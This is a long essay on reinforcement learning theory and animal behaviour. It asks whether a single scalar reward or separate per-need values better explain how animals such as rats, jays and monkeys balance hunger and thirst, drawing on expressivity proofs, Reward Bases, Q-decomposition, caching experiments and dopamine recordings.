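Suppose a rat chooses twice a day between a pellet and a sip, and wants the smaller of its two daily totals to be as large as possible, so it should have one of each. If the state omits the first choice, a Markov reward cannot make the second choice depend on it. If the state includes the day's totals, the reward can be the increase in the smaller total. A first pellet then gives a reward of 0, a sip after it gives 1, and a second pellet gives 0. These rewards add up to the smaller total at the end of the day, so this scalar reward ranks all policies and all lotteries correctly.

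Hunger and thirst are running totals of a sort, since each reflects what the body has taken in and used. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes recent work on "stock-augmented" agents. These agents can pursue goals such as keeping a return within a given range, which is close to what a homeostatic animal does.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a preference that no Markov reward can express because the state omits what the agent did earlier. In a version with food and water, a rat visits two patches that each have both. It may eat at the first and drink at the second, or the reverse, but it may not do the same thing at both. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable plans optimal. Then eating and drinking must be equally good at the first patch, and also at the second, so eating at both patches is optimal too.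 A Markov reward can express the preference if the state records what the rat did at the first patch.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so such tasks are not limited to contrived examples.

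Whether a scalar reward can express an attitude to risk also depends on what the state includes. Skalse and Abate show that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward on the same states has a return equal to a standard risk-averse function of another reward's return, such as its square root. If the state also includes the running total of the original reward (and a count of steps, if there is discounting), the new reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk-averse utilities is therefore correct if we may enlarge the state, and otherwise mostly false.

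Bowling and colleagues recommend the same remedy for an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance, but it only partly works here. In their example, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so the total is always 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can follow this policy, and a scalar reward can make the policy optimal.

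The ranking of other options is still wrong, because a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. A certain pellet scores 1 and no pellet scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the agent prefers no pellet to an even chance of one. No expected utility can produce this ranking, because the expected utility of the toss must be halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes.

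### Preferences that extra state cannot repair

The max-min rule for expected totals fails for the same reason. Suppose a rat can have 1 unit of food, 1 unit of water, or a fair coin toss between them. Either certain option leaves one expected total at 0, so it scores 0. The toss makes both expected totals 0.5, so it scores 0.5. The rat is therefore indifferent between food and water but prefers the toss to either. This violates independence because, if food and water are equally good, replacing one with the other on tails should make no difference. Adding a variable to the state cannot help, because any expected utility for the toss is still an average of two equal numbers.

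It is hard to see why an animal would want this. After the toss, the rat has either food or water, so the smaller of its actual totals is 0 whichever way the coin lands. A parent with one sweet and two children may reasonably prefer to toss a coin because each child then gets a fair chance, but hunger and thirst are not owed fairness. Many tosses would give the rat a balanced diet, but a preference for a balanced diet is about actual totals, and a scalar reward on the augmented state can express it.

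*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) suggests a partial solution. It applies independence to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own randomising, so an agent can value randomising for its own sake without violating the axiom. This exemption would not cover a coin that an experimenter tosses. The resulting bonus also rewards unpredictable action in general rather than a balance between food and water.

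Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that with the state fixed, setting a minimum expected return for each of several rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies. This works as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. With the two patches, for example, minimums of 1 food and 1 water exclude both eating twice and drinking twice, with no need for memory.

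But the minimums apply to averages. A rat that tosses a coin at each patch also averages 1 food and 1 water, so it meets the minimums even though half the time it gets only food or only water. Recording the first choice solves the problem more reliably.

Bowling and colleagues show how a minimum on an average can conflict with independence. In a version of their example that uses food and water, a trip to a dry field gains a rat 1 food and loses it 1 water, while a trip to a stream gains it 1 water. The rat maximises expected food, provided that its expected change in water is not negative. It therefore prefers a coin toss between field and stream (0.5 food, no change in water) to a certain trip to the field, because the certain trip breaks the water rule. Mixing each option equally with a trip to the stream changes the toss to 0.25 food and 0.5 water, and the field to 0.5 food and no change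 in water. Both mixtures satisfy the rule, so the rat prefers the one with the field, which has more food. Its preference has reversed even though both options were mixed with the same third option, which violates independence.

They also point out that such a rule conflicts with the weaker and more plausible principle that what is best after a given history should not depend on alternatives that never happened. Suppose the rat accepts the mixture and, by chance, ends up going to the field. The rule permits that trip only because the rat might have gone to the stream instead, but the water it would have drunk there does nothing for its thirst now.

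*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that the form of biological needs prevents a scalar reward from expressing them, because they are minimal criteria and violate the independence axiom. The argument is sound for minimums on averages. But the minimums that matter most to an animal apply to its actual condition, such as the level of hydration below which it dies. A scalar reward can include a large penalty for falling below that level, and the resulting preferences satisfy independence.

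### Needs with different discount rates

The difference in urgency between pain and hunger doesn't by itself rule out a single reward signal that combines them. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single signal could do this, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a burn gets worse within seconds and a food deficit over hours, so an agent with one discount factor for both would still deal with the burn first. An animal that discounts future relief from two needs at different rates is harder to describe with a single reward.

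Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates it with an agent that either works or plays at each step, which we can think of as a day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums:

| Plan | Value today |
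|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. A rat with the same preferences, with drinking in place of play and eating in place of work, would keep drinking while always planning to eat the next day.

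The conflict arises because the agent's weights change over time. Today, it gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, but when tomorrow arrives, it gives both a weight of 1. Pitis proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable on the original states. If the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and rank two options equally whenever every separate objective does, then by Harsanyi's theorem the weights must be constant. Constant weights are consistent over time only if the discount factors are equal.

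He fixes this by adding one number per objective to the state, which tracks that objective's weight. If the combined discount factor is 0.9, the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, each day and leaves the weight on work at 1. On the second day, another day of play followed by work is worth 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.98, while starting work immediately is worth 3. The agent now starts work as planned, and a single Markov reward on the larger state is enough.

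For a recurring need, this remedy may be worse than the problem. After ten days the weight on play is about 0.003. A rat that treated thirst this way would soon hardly respond to it. Pitis recognises that full consistency makes an agent's initial preferences govern all its later choices. He proposes a compromise in which the weights gradually return to their starting values. In one variant, the agent comes to value one day of play in every ten. With a moderate setting, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.2.

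Keramati and Gutkin avoid the problem by using the same discount factor for every need. Whether animals do so is an empirical question.

### Do animals satisfy the axioms?

A change in an animal's needs can make its choices seem to violate the axioms. Our rat first picks a pellet over a sip (5 against 3), but after two pellets it picks the sip (3 against 1). This violates no axiom, because the rat made the two choices in different internal states. To find a real violation, an experimenter has to hold hunger and thirst constant.

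This complicates the obvious test of independence, which is to find amounts of food and water that a rat likes equally and see whether it prefers a coin toss between them. If the rat is 3 units short of both and makes two choices in a row, a pellet and a sip give it a total reward of 10, while two pellets give it only 8, so it has an ordinary reason to like a toss that might give it one of each. A preference for the toss would violate independence only if the rat made one choice per trial and started each trial with the same deficits.

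Human violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's model are well documented, and Bowling and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird that shows them. They also give an example of inconsistency over time, in which someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but takes the $100 once the hundredth day arrives.

They reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of an agent pursuing it. The person who takes the $100 may have a consistent goal but have failed to act on it. A rat that misjudged how often a lever delivered a reward could make choices that violate independence even if its goals did not.

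Pitis has more doubts about applying the axioms to histories. People often judge how things turned out partly by what might have happened instead, so it isn't clear that their preferences over histories should satisfy independence, even if they make no mistakes.

The appeal to error is reasonable within limits, but if a defender of the scalar account can call every violation a mistake, no choice an animal makes could count against the account. One way to tell errors from goals is to see whether the violations fade as the animal learns the odds. If a well-trained rat still preferred the coin toss when it started each trial with the same deficits, it would be more natural to conclude that its preferences did not fit any single expected reward.

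## Values learned for each need, and what happens when needs change

A scalar reward can express most of the preferences an animal is likely to have, but the animal still has to learn what its options are worth. On the vector account, it learns this separately for each kind of outcome and considers its needs only when it chooses.

### The Reward Bases equations

Millidge and colleagues give this account an exact form. Let x be the rat's surroundings, leaving out its hunger and thirst, and let r_f(x) and r_w(x) be the food and water it gets there. Its reward is

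r(x) = m_f r_f(x) + m_w r_w(x),

or Σ mᵢrᵢ(x) for any number of outcome types. The rat does not learn from this total. It keeps one value for food and one for water, and corrects each with its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x).

This is ordinary TD learning applied to one type of outcome at a time, with x′ as the next situation. The need weights do not appear in this rule, so V_f(x) is a forecast of food to come, in discounted units of food, however hungry the rat is. The weights enter only when the rat compares its options:

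V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x).

Suppose a light comes on one step before 1 unit of food arrives, and a tone sounds one step before 2 units of water. With γ = 0.9, a trained rat gives the light a food value of 0.9 and the tone a water value of 1.8. If its weights are 3 for food and 2 for water, the light is worth 2.7 and the tone 3.6. If the rat then drinks until its water weight is 0.5, the tone's value immediately falls to 0.9 without any relearning.

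The proof that this agent has the same values as an ordinary TD learner while the weights stay constant takes two steps:

V(x) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ(xₜ)] = Σᵢ mᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(xₜ)] = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(x).

The two agents also agree throughout training if they start with matching values and use the same learning rate, because the weighted sum of the separate errors, Σ mᵢδᵢ, equals the ordinary TD error, r(x) + γV(x′) − V(x).

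The rearrangement depends on two conditions. We can move mᵢ outside the sum over time only if it is the same at every step. And the expectation E must cover the same possible futures for food as for water, so both values must assume the same behaviour. Millidge and colleagues state the first condition, while the second is implicit in their notation. (The discount factor must also be the same for every outcome type. They point out that separate discount factors would break the equality.)

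They illustrate the result with an agent that wanders at random for 1,000 steps around a room of 36 squares containing three different objects. It learns a separate value map for each object. With all three weights at 1, the maps add up to the single map an ordinary TD learner learns. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the weighted sum immediately gives a map for an agent that wants the first object, wants the second half as much and doesn't want the third.

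PVLV, a model of the brain's dopamine system by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, has a similar arrangement. It is named for two subsystems, "primary value", which learns to expect rewards when they arrive, and "learned value", which attaches value to the cues before them. In versions that run on Axon, the group's software for simulating spiking neurons, each kind of outcome has its own channel, and the current need for that outcome scales the channel's contribution. A cue for water therefore stops attracting the simulated animal once it has drunk enough. However, the channels feed a common dopamine signal, so PVLV keeps outcomes more separate in its representations than in its learning.

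### Eating changes the weights

The first condition fails whenever an animal eats, because eating reduces hunger. Our rat is 3 units short of food and 2 short of water. With squared needs, its total drive is 13 and its need weights are 6 and 4. Suppose it has to choose between two enclosures and cannot leave the one it enters. One holds three pellets, and the other holds two pellets and a sip of water. Ignoring discounting, the scores are:

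| Enclosure | Score with frozen weights | Actual fall in total drive |
|---|---|---|
| Three pellets | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 13 − 4 = 9 |
| Two pellets and a sip | 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 | 13 − 2 = 11 |

The rat picks the three pellets, although the other enclosure would reduce its total drive more. After two pellets it is only 1 unit short of food, so a third pellet would reduce its total drive by 1, while a sip would reduce it by 3. The rat chooses wrongly because the frozen weights still assign a value of 6 to the pellet and 4 to the sip.

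This reversal doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) defines the weight for a resource as its desired level minus its current level, which gives our rat weights of 3 and 2. It derives the weight from a desirability measure equal to minus half the squared deviation, so every number in the table halves and the enclosures stay in the same order.

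When the weights change over time, the error in the rat's estimate is

Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ (mᵢ,ₜ − mᵢ,₀) rᵢ(xₜ)],

where mᵢ,₀ is the weight at the moment of choice and mᵢ,ₜ is the weight when the outcome arrives. (This takes the correct reward for each outcome to be its amount times the weight on arrival.) The error is small if the outcomes come before the weights have changed much. As with eating in small bites, it also does little harm if the rat can choose again after each item. The trouble comes with choices that commit an animal for some time, such as a long journey or a decision about what food to store.

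One way to remove the error is to apply the weights when outcomes arrive instead of when the animal chooses. Millidge and colleagues discuss an earlier model that does this by multiplying each reward by the current need inside the prediction error, then adding up the separate values without weighting them again. They object that such an agent responds to a new need only after it has experienced the reward in that state. Weighting at the moment of choice avoids this delay, but it ignores how needs will change, which an agent that weights rewards on arrival can learn to take into account.

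Needs may also affect what an animal stores. Fish that first meet a stimulus while hungry later choose it over an equally palatable alternative more often than fish that first meet it while sated. The basic Reward Bases rule cannot explain this, because the values it learns depend on the amount of food, regardless of hunger. Van Swieten and Bogacz multiply the prediction error by the need weight, and their update rule multiplies it by the weight again, so learning speed depends on the weight squared. With their weights of 0.2 for a nearly balanced animal and 2 for a depleted one, the depleted animal learns 100 times as fast. If the basic learning rate is 0.1, the nearly balanced animal learns only 18% of the true value in 50 trials, while the depleted animal learns almost all of it.

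This difference fades with training, since both animals' estimates approach the same value. Until then, an animal that explored while full will undervalue food sources once it gets hungry, even though its weights respond immediately.

### Stored values depend on past behaviour

Even if the weights stay constant during each choice, stored values can be wrong after an animal changes its behaviour. Suppose a path leads to a fork where a rat can have 1 unit of food or 1 unit of water, but not both. The rat has always been hungry and taken the food. The path's food value is therefore 1 (again ignoring discounting), and its water value is 0 because the rat has never taken the water.

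Now the rat is thirsty and not hungry, with weights of 0 for food and 1 for water. It can take the path or drink 0.2 units from a nearby puddle. The path scores 0 and the puddle scores 0.2, so the rat drinks from the puddle, although it could have had five times as much water at the fork. The stored value accurately records what used to happen when the rat took the path, but the rat would now behave differently at the fork.

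When the weights on the reward types change, the model from Millidge and colleagues can instantly recompute the value of a given way of behaving, but not always the optimal value. They write that it generalises instantly to the *optimal* value function for any weighted combination of the reward types, and the fork is a counterexample. Its optimal value is the larger of the two weights, since the rat can take whichever outcome it wants more. That value is 1 for weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If fixed food and water values gave the right weighted sum in the first two cases, they would give 2 in the third.

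This matters less for many of the experiments they want to explain. In a Pavlovian experiment, the outcome follows the cue whatever the animal does, so there is no fork. It may matter more in their simulated room, where the valuable object changes from time to time. Their agent adapts quickly after each change but needs some retraining, which they attribute to imprecise values learned from limited experience. Part of the reason could also be that, while heading for one object, the agent learned the values of the others under the wrong behaviour.

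Random exploration would reduce the problem. A rat that picked at random at the fork would store a value of 0.5 for both food and water. When thirsty, it would correctly choose the path over a puddle of 0.2 units. But it would wrongly choose a puddle of 0.6 units over the path, because it would value the path at 0.5 when it could get 1 unit there. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar weakness around danger. An agent that values each option as if its later actions will be random avoids crossing a bridge, because a random walker would probably fall off.

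### What happens when each need has its own learner

The rat could avoid storing a water value of 0 by learning each need's value as if that need alone would control its later choices. The water value would then be 1, because it would be learned as if the rat turned towards the water at the fork. The food value would also be 1.

But a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, with both weights at 1, now values the fork at 2 even though it can get only 1 there. If another path leads to a patch with 0.75 units of food and 0.75 units of water, for a total of 1.5, the rat still chooses the fork and gets 0.5 less.

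Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this design. In their scheme, each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own action values (Q-values). A central arbitrator adds the values up and takes the action with the highest total. The result depends on which of two standard rules the subagents use to learn. In Q-learning, a subagent updates its estimate using the next action that would be best for itself. In Sarsa, it uses the next action that the arbitrator actually takes:

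Q-learning target: rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qᵢ(x′, a)

Sarsa target: rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a′), where a′ is the arbitrator's choice.

Russell and Zimdars show that subagents using Sarsa produce a globally optimal policy, whereas subagents using Q-learning generally do not. The error comes from adding separate maximums. At the fork, the largest food value plus the largest water value is 1 + 1 = 2, but no single action has a total above 1. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses Russell and Zimdars's name for this error, the "illusion of control".

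The illusion can stop an agent from acting at all, as in this example adapted from Laroche and colleagues. Our rat stands between food worth 3 and water worth 2, and the trial ends as soon as it takes either. With γ = 0.9, eating scores 3 and drinking scores 2. Waiting scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.5, because the food learner's value is calculated as if the rat will eat on the next step, and the water learner's as if it will drink. The scores are the same on every step, so the rat waits forever. This happens whenever γ is above 0.6.

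They compare the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it is equally hungry and thirsty, but point out that the cause is different. Our rat clearly prefers the food. Breaking ties at random would not help it either, because waiting scores higher than every other option.

Such traps cannot arise if no action is worse for any learner than waiting a turn. Most navigation tasks don't meet this condition, because a step towards the food may be a step away from the water. Laroche and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, with a separate learner for each possible fruit position. With γ = 0.9, their character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played nearly optimally. It also played well at γ = 0.9 when each learner evaluated the arbitrator's policy, although it had some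 difficulty finishing the last fruits.

Evaluating the shared policy corrects the fork's value from 2 to 1, but it doesn't help a rat that has always been hungry. The water learner stores a value of 0 because the shared policy was to take the food, so the rat goes back to the puddle when it becomes thirsty. The optimality result assumes that the subagents' rewards and the way they are combined stay the same, but here the weights have changed.

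The remaining remedy is to include hunger and thirst in the state. Laroche and colleagues prove that learners which evaluate the shared policy reach the optimum if each of them has access to the full state. For our rat, the full state includes H as well as x. Each learner would store a value Qᵢ(x, H, a), and would learn it from rewards that already reflect the need at the time:

Qᵢ(x, H, a) = E[mᵢ(H)rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, H′, a′)].

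Here a′ is the action with the highest total value in the new state. Adding these equations gives the ordinary equation for the optimal value of a single scalar reward, Σ mᵢ(H)rᵢ, on the augmented state. With squared needs, the exact drive reduction also splits into a food part and a water part, so we could use those parts instead. The rat could learn either the total or its components and end up with the same policy.

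Reward Bases is a restricted version of this solution. The full solution allows any function of x, H and a, but Reward Bases requires each component to be the product of a weight that depends only on need and a stored value that depends only on the surroundings and action. This restriction lets the agent respond to a new need without further learning. It also explains both failures, because a product of this form cannot represent a meal that changes the weights, or a fork where the rat's choice depends on its needs.

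### Do animals choose for needs they do not have yet?

The two forms predict different choices when an animal's present and future needs conflict. An animal that weights stored values by its present needs should choose as though those needs will last, while one that uses the full solution should account for the needs it will have when the outcome arrives. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in psychology is a similar claim about foresight. It holds that only humans can act for a future need they don't currently feel.

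Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006) offered two squirrel monkeys a choice between one date and four. Eating dates makes the monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters had taken away their water. A monkey got its water back after 30 minutes if it chose one date and after three hours if it chose four. The monkeys at first preferred four dates but gradually shifted to one. Rats in a similar experiment did not shift.

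Over repeated trials, the unpleasant wait could have lowered the value of choosing four dates without the monkeys imagining being thirsty. Like the rats' warming in advance, even this kind of learning is a problem for an agent that weights its values by present need, because a monkey that isn't thirsty when it chooses has a water weight of zero. An agent that weights outcomes by its need when they arrive would learn to take one date. The simple vector account could still hold if the monkeys were already slightly thirsty, since water would then have some weight. The result came from only two monkeys and needs replication, and Paxton and Hampton (2009) found no comparable shift in rhesus monkeys.

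Food-storing birds are a more natural test, because they hide food they will eat later. Their present needs affect what they hide. Feeding scrub-jays a powdered food, which they cannot store, reduces how much they then cache. In 2007 Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used specific satiety, the loss of appetite for a food an animal has just eaten. They fed western scrub-jays one food before letting them cache, and a different food before letting them recover their caches, so the food the birds did not want while caching was the one they would want at recovery. After experience with recovery, the birds shifted towards caching that food. Cheke and Clayton later reported a similar result in Eurasian jays.

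*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes an explanation that involves no planning. When a jay recovers food that it now wants, it may remember caching it, and this success may make it more likely to repeat that action in the second and third caching sessions. As with the monkeys, this learning would still make the birds' choices depend on their needs at recovery, a dependence that fixed values multiplied by present needs cannot produce.

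A different experiment, by Raby and colleagues in 2007, gave the birds no chance to learn from recovering food they had cached. On six days, scrub-jays spent the morning in one of two compartments, only one of which had breakfast. Then, one evening, they could cache in both compartments for the first time, and they stored more food in the one where they had gone hungry. Past success at recovering food cannot explain this, but the jays may tend to put food where they have seen little of it.

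Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment to separate that tendency from planning. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in a repeating three-day order, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. If the sequence began with peanuts in compartment A, then after nine days a bird had found peanuts there twice and macadamias once, but the pattern implied macadamias on the tenth day. A bird that plans should store peanuts in A, whereas a bird that evens out past supplies should store macadamias. The jays did neither, and the best explanation was that they spread their caches evenly. A second experiment with eight of the birds, which compared food with no food, had the same result. These experiments tested whether the birds anticipate where food will be, so they don't directly contradict the results with specific satiety, but they weaken the case for planning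 in general.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, asked whether a model without planning could account for the whole literature. Their simulated birds have a separate hunger variable for each type of food and a learned tendency to cache each food in each place. Finding good food at recovery strengthens this tendency, and finding spoiled or missing food weakens it. It also grows slowly whenever a caching place is available and the bird is hungry for that food, which lets the model explain experiments with no recovery during training. The birds remember what they cached, where and when, but never simulate the future.

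The model matched 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning, at least as well as an alternative that replays past events to plan ahead. Simulations with as many birds as the real experiments reproduced the most relevant statistical results only about half of the time. With ten times as many birds, this rose to 85–90%. Brea and colleagues suggest that small samples could also explain why a later attempt to repeat the breakfast experiments with six Canada jays failed. However, they fitted the model to each experiment separately, and a single set of parameters did not capture the differences between experiments. The model therefore shows that planning isn't necessary to explain the results, but it is weaker evidence that real birds use this mechanism.

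It is also unclear whether jays consider when they will recover their food. An animal that maximises discounted reward should prefer to store food where it can recover it sooner. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that birds cached equally in trays they would recover after 1, 25 and 49 hours. They may value these delays equally or not represent them at all. Scrub-jays also keep caching even when they never recover anything, so their caching may be a poor measure of what they expect. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, quoted in Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*, doubts that scrub-jays show similar flexibility outside food storage.

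People can make this kind of choice without any training. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. The workers also made the choice at one of these two times. The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit were:

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
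|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Future hunger raised the percentage by an average of 33 points (the difference between the columns), and present hunger raised it by 19 (the difference between the rows). People therefore took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected their choices, which it would not have done if they had anticipated their needs perfectly. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin later modelled people's predictions of their future tastes as a mixture of those tastes and their present ones. If we treat the percentages as a rough measure of how much people wanted the unhealthy snacks, present hunger makes up a little over a third of the mixture.

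A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let the workers choose again for immediate consumption, and many more picked an unhealthy snack. Underestimated hunger can't fully explain the change, since some of the workers had been just as hungry when they first chose. Temptation probably also played a part. Fisher and Rangel (2014) avoided the contrast between healthy and unhealthy options by asking people to bid for snacks. Hungry people bid about 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid about 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

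## Where several needs are combined into one number

A rat can't walk to the food hopper and the water spout at the same time, so its hunger and thirst have to be combined at some point before it moves. A scalar reward combines them before the rat has learned anything, whereas on the vector account they are combined when the rat chooses. Other possibilities exist, and they differ in what the rat has to remember and in how its neurons should behave.

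### From fitness to action

| Where the needs meet | What the animal stores | What can still change later | What a recording should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary fitness | Nothing about fitness | Inherited wiring, over generations | No particular pattern |
| Reward signal | One value for each combination of surroundings and internal state | Nothing without new experience, although a new need brings up a different stored value | Equal responses to food and water that the animal wants equally |
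| Prediction error | Separate values that share one error | The weight on each value, if the values have stayed distinct | Reward inputs that differ by type, but error neurons that all respond alike |
| Value at the time of choice | One forecast for each type of outcome | The weight on each forecast | Error neurons that differ by type, and other neurons that follow the total |
| Contest between actions | One set of action tendencies for each need | The strength of each need | Competing action signals, and no neurons that follow the total |

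Fitness differs from the rest because no animal computes it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that evolution has a single objective, reproduction, but has produced animals that want food, water, sex and company without needing any idea of reproduction as a goal. We can't infer from the single objective how many signals the animal uses. Similarly, a grower who cares only about profit might still install separate devices to control a greenhouse's temperature and humidity.

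In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx distinguishes two requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in us. It should provide an update signal simple enough to be innate, and it should be something the agent is trying to achieve. Recordings of neurons provide evidence mainly about the update signal.

The remaining places where needs can be combined differ in how much information the rat can recover later. If it combines food and water when it chooses, it can reweight its stored forecasts as soon as its thirst changes. If it combined them in the reward, it may have stored a value of 3 for a light that predicts food and 3 for a tone that predicts water, with no way to tell from the values which came from food and which from water. Once it has drunk its fill, it can rely only on what it learned while hungry and not very thirsty.

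With a shared prediction error, the rat keeps separate values for food and water but updates both with the same signal. When food follows the light, a positive error raises every value that can change at that moment. The light's water value therefore rises too, unless something marks which outcome arrived, as PVLV's separate channels do.

In a contest between actions, each need pushes toward the action that serves it best, and the strongest push wins. The pushes must be comparable but are not added together, so a contest can choose differently from a sum when one outcome serves two needs. Suppose a rat's hunger and thirst both have a weight of 1, and it can have either a pellet with 1 unit of food or a piece of fruit with 0.75 units each of food and water. If the rat adds the values, it takes the fruit, at 1.5 against 1. In a strict contest, it takes the pellet, because the strongest single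 push is from hunger toward the pellet.

Adding at the time of choice has a difficulty of its own, because values that the rat learned separately may not add up to the right total. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, propose a way round it. Their agent pays a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving, and it replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a softened version. They have an exact guarantee when the combined reward is

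r = τ log(w_f e^(r_f/τ) + w_w e^(r_w/τ)),

where w_f and w_w are the priorities of food and water and τ sets the amount of softening. If the agent combines its separately learned values by the same formula, it behaves optimally for that reward.

However, this formula favours a large amount of one resource over a balance of both. With τ = 1 and priorities of 0.5 each, 4 units of food and no water score 3.3, while 2 units of each score only 2. If need is measured as the square of each shortfall, a rat 4 units short of both would get a reward of 16 from the first option and 24 from the second. The exact guarantee therefore doesn't cover the preference for balance that makes homeostatic reward attractive. Mahajan and Seymour report that a plain weighted sum also does better in their framework than adding ordinary Q-values.

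### Does a scalar reward presuppose a vector?

The drive-reduction reward, D(H) − D(H + K), takes the internal state H and the outcome vector K as inputs. A defender of the vector account can therefore object that the scalar account keeps the vector but moves it into the body, which the formalism treats as part of the environment rather than the agent.

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe a "reward paradox" that stems from a similar worry. A video game program awards points, but an animal in nature gets only observations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. The paper describes reward in homeostatic theories as a multidimensional quantity that reflects the easing of several needs.

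They accept that one could treat hunger as external to the agent, like the presence of an apple. But a hamburger may also be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and they find it harder to call moods and moral attitudes part of the environment. The textbook definition of the environment is whatever the agent can't change at will. Exam nerves fit that definition, since few people can simply decide not to be nervous, but it is less clear whether moral convictions do.

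Defenders of scalar reward have a good answer to the main objection. Everyone agrees that an animal has several sensors, but the dispute is about how many reward signals the learner receives. A robot vacuum cleaner might have a dirt sensor, a bump sensor and a battery gauge, and its designers could still train it on a single score. Vamplew and colleagues note that salt alone affects taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration, but it doesn't follow that the animal learns three values for salt.

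This answer works only if we specify what the learner is. In Reward Bases, the part that learns about food receives one number, the amount of food, and the part that learns about water receives another, so each part on its own has a scalar reward. The scalar account differs from the vector account only if it means that every part receives the *same* number, which experiments can test.

The anatomy allows for either possibility. Dopamine cells have large, branching axons, which suggests that they broadcast the same error widely. But according to figures that Millidge and colleagues cite, a single cell's axon covers on average only 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain, and dopamine is concentrated enough to act only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where it is released. Different regions could therefore receive different errors.

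Vamplew and colleagues argue that even a single brain-wide signal would not show that the scalar account is right, because evolution would have built that signal to serve several objectives. This seems to me the weakest of their biological claims, because the scalar account has always allowed its one number to serve several needs. Their point about dopamine is stronger. Dopamine behaves like a prediction error rather than reward itself, since a fully expected reward triggers no dopamine release. Dopamine recordings are therefore direct evidence about the error but only indirect evidence about the reward.

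### Dopamine responses to food and juice cues

Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, tested whether dopamine cells respond to a reward's overall worth. Two monkeys first chose between cues for different juices, in safe or risky amounts. In every set of three cues, a monkey that usually chose A over B and B over C also usually chose A over C. The experimenters then found how much blackcurrant juice each monkey valued as much as each cue, which put all the cues on one scale.

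The dopamine responses matched each monkey's preferences. One monkey cared which juice it got but not about risk, and its cells responded to juice type but not to risk. The other monkey also preferred risky rewards, and its cells responded to both. About two-thirds of the 77 cells individually tracked value.

In a more demanding test, Lak and colleagues offered the second monkey either juice or a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut, and recorded from 20 more cells. In 15 of them, the response to a cue rose significantly with the value of the reward it predicted. They concluded that dopamine cells put even food and drink on a common scale.

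More recent work ties dopamine closely to how much an animal wants a reward at a given moment. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. The monkeys' bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. But every reward was juice, so the experiment can't show whether food and water have separate prediction errors.

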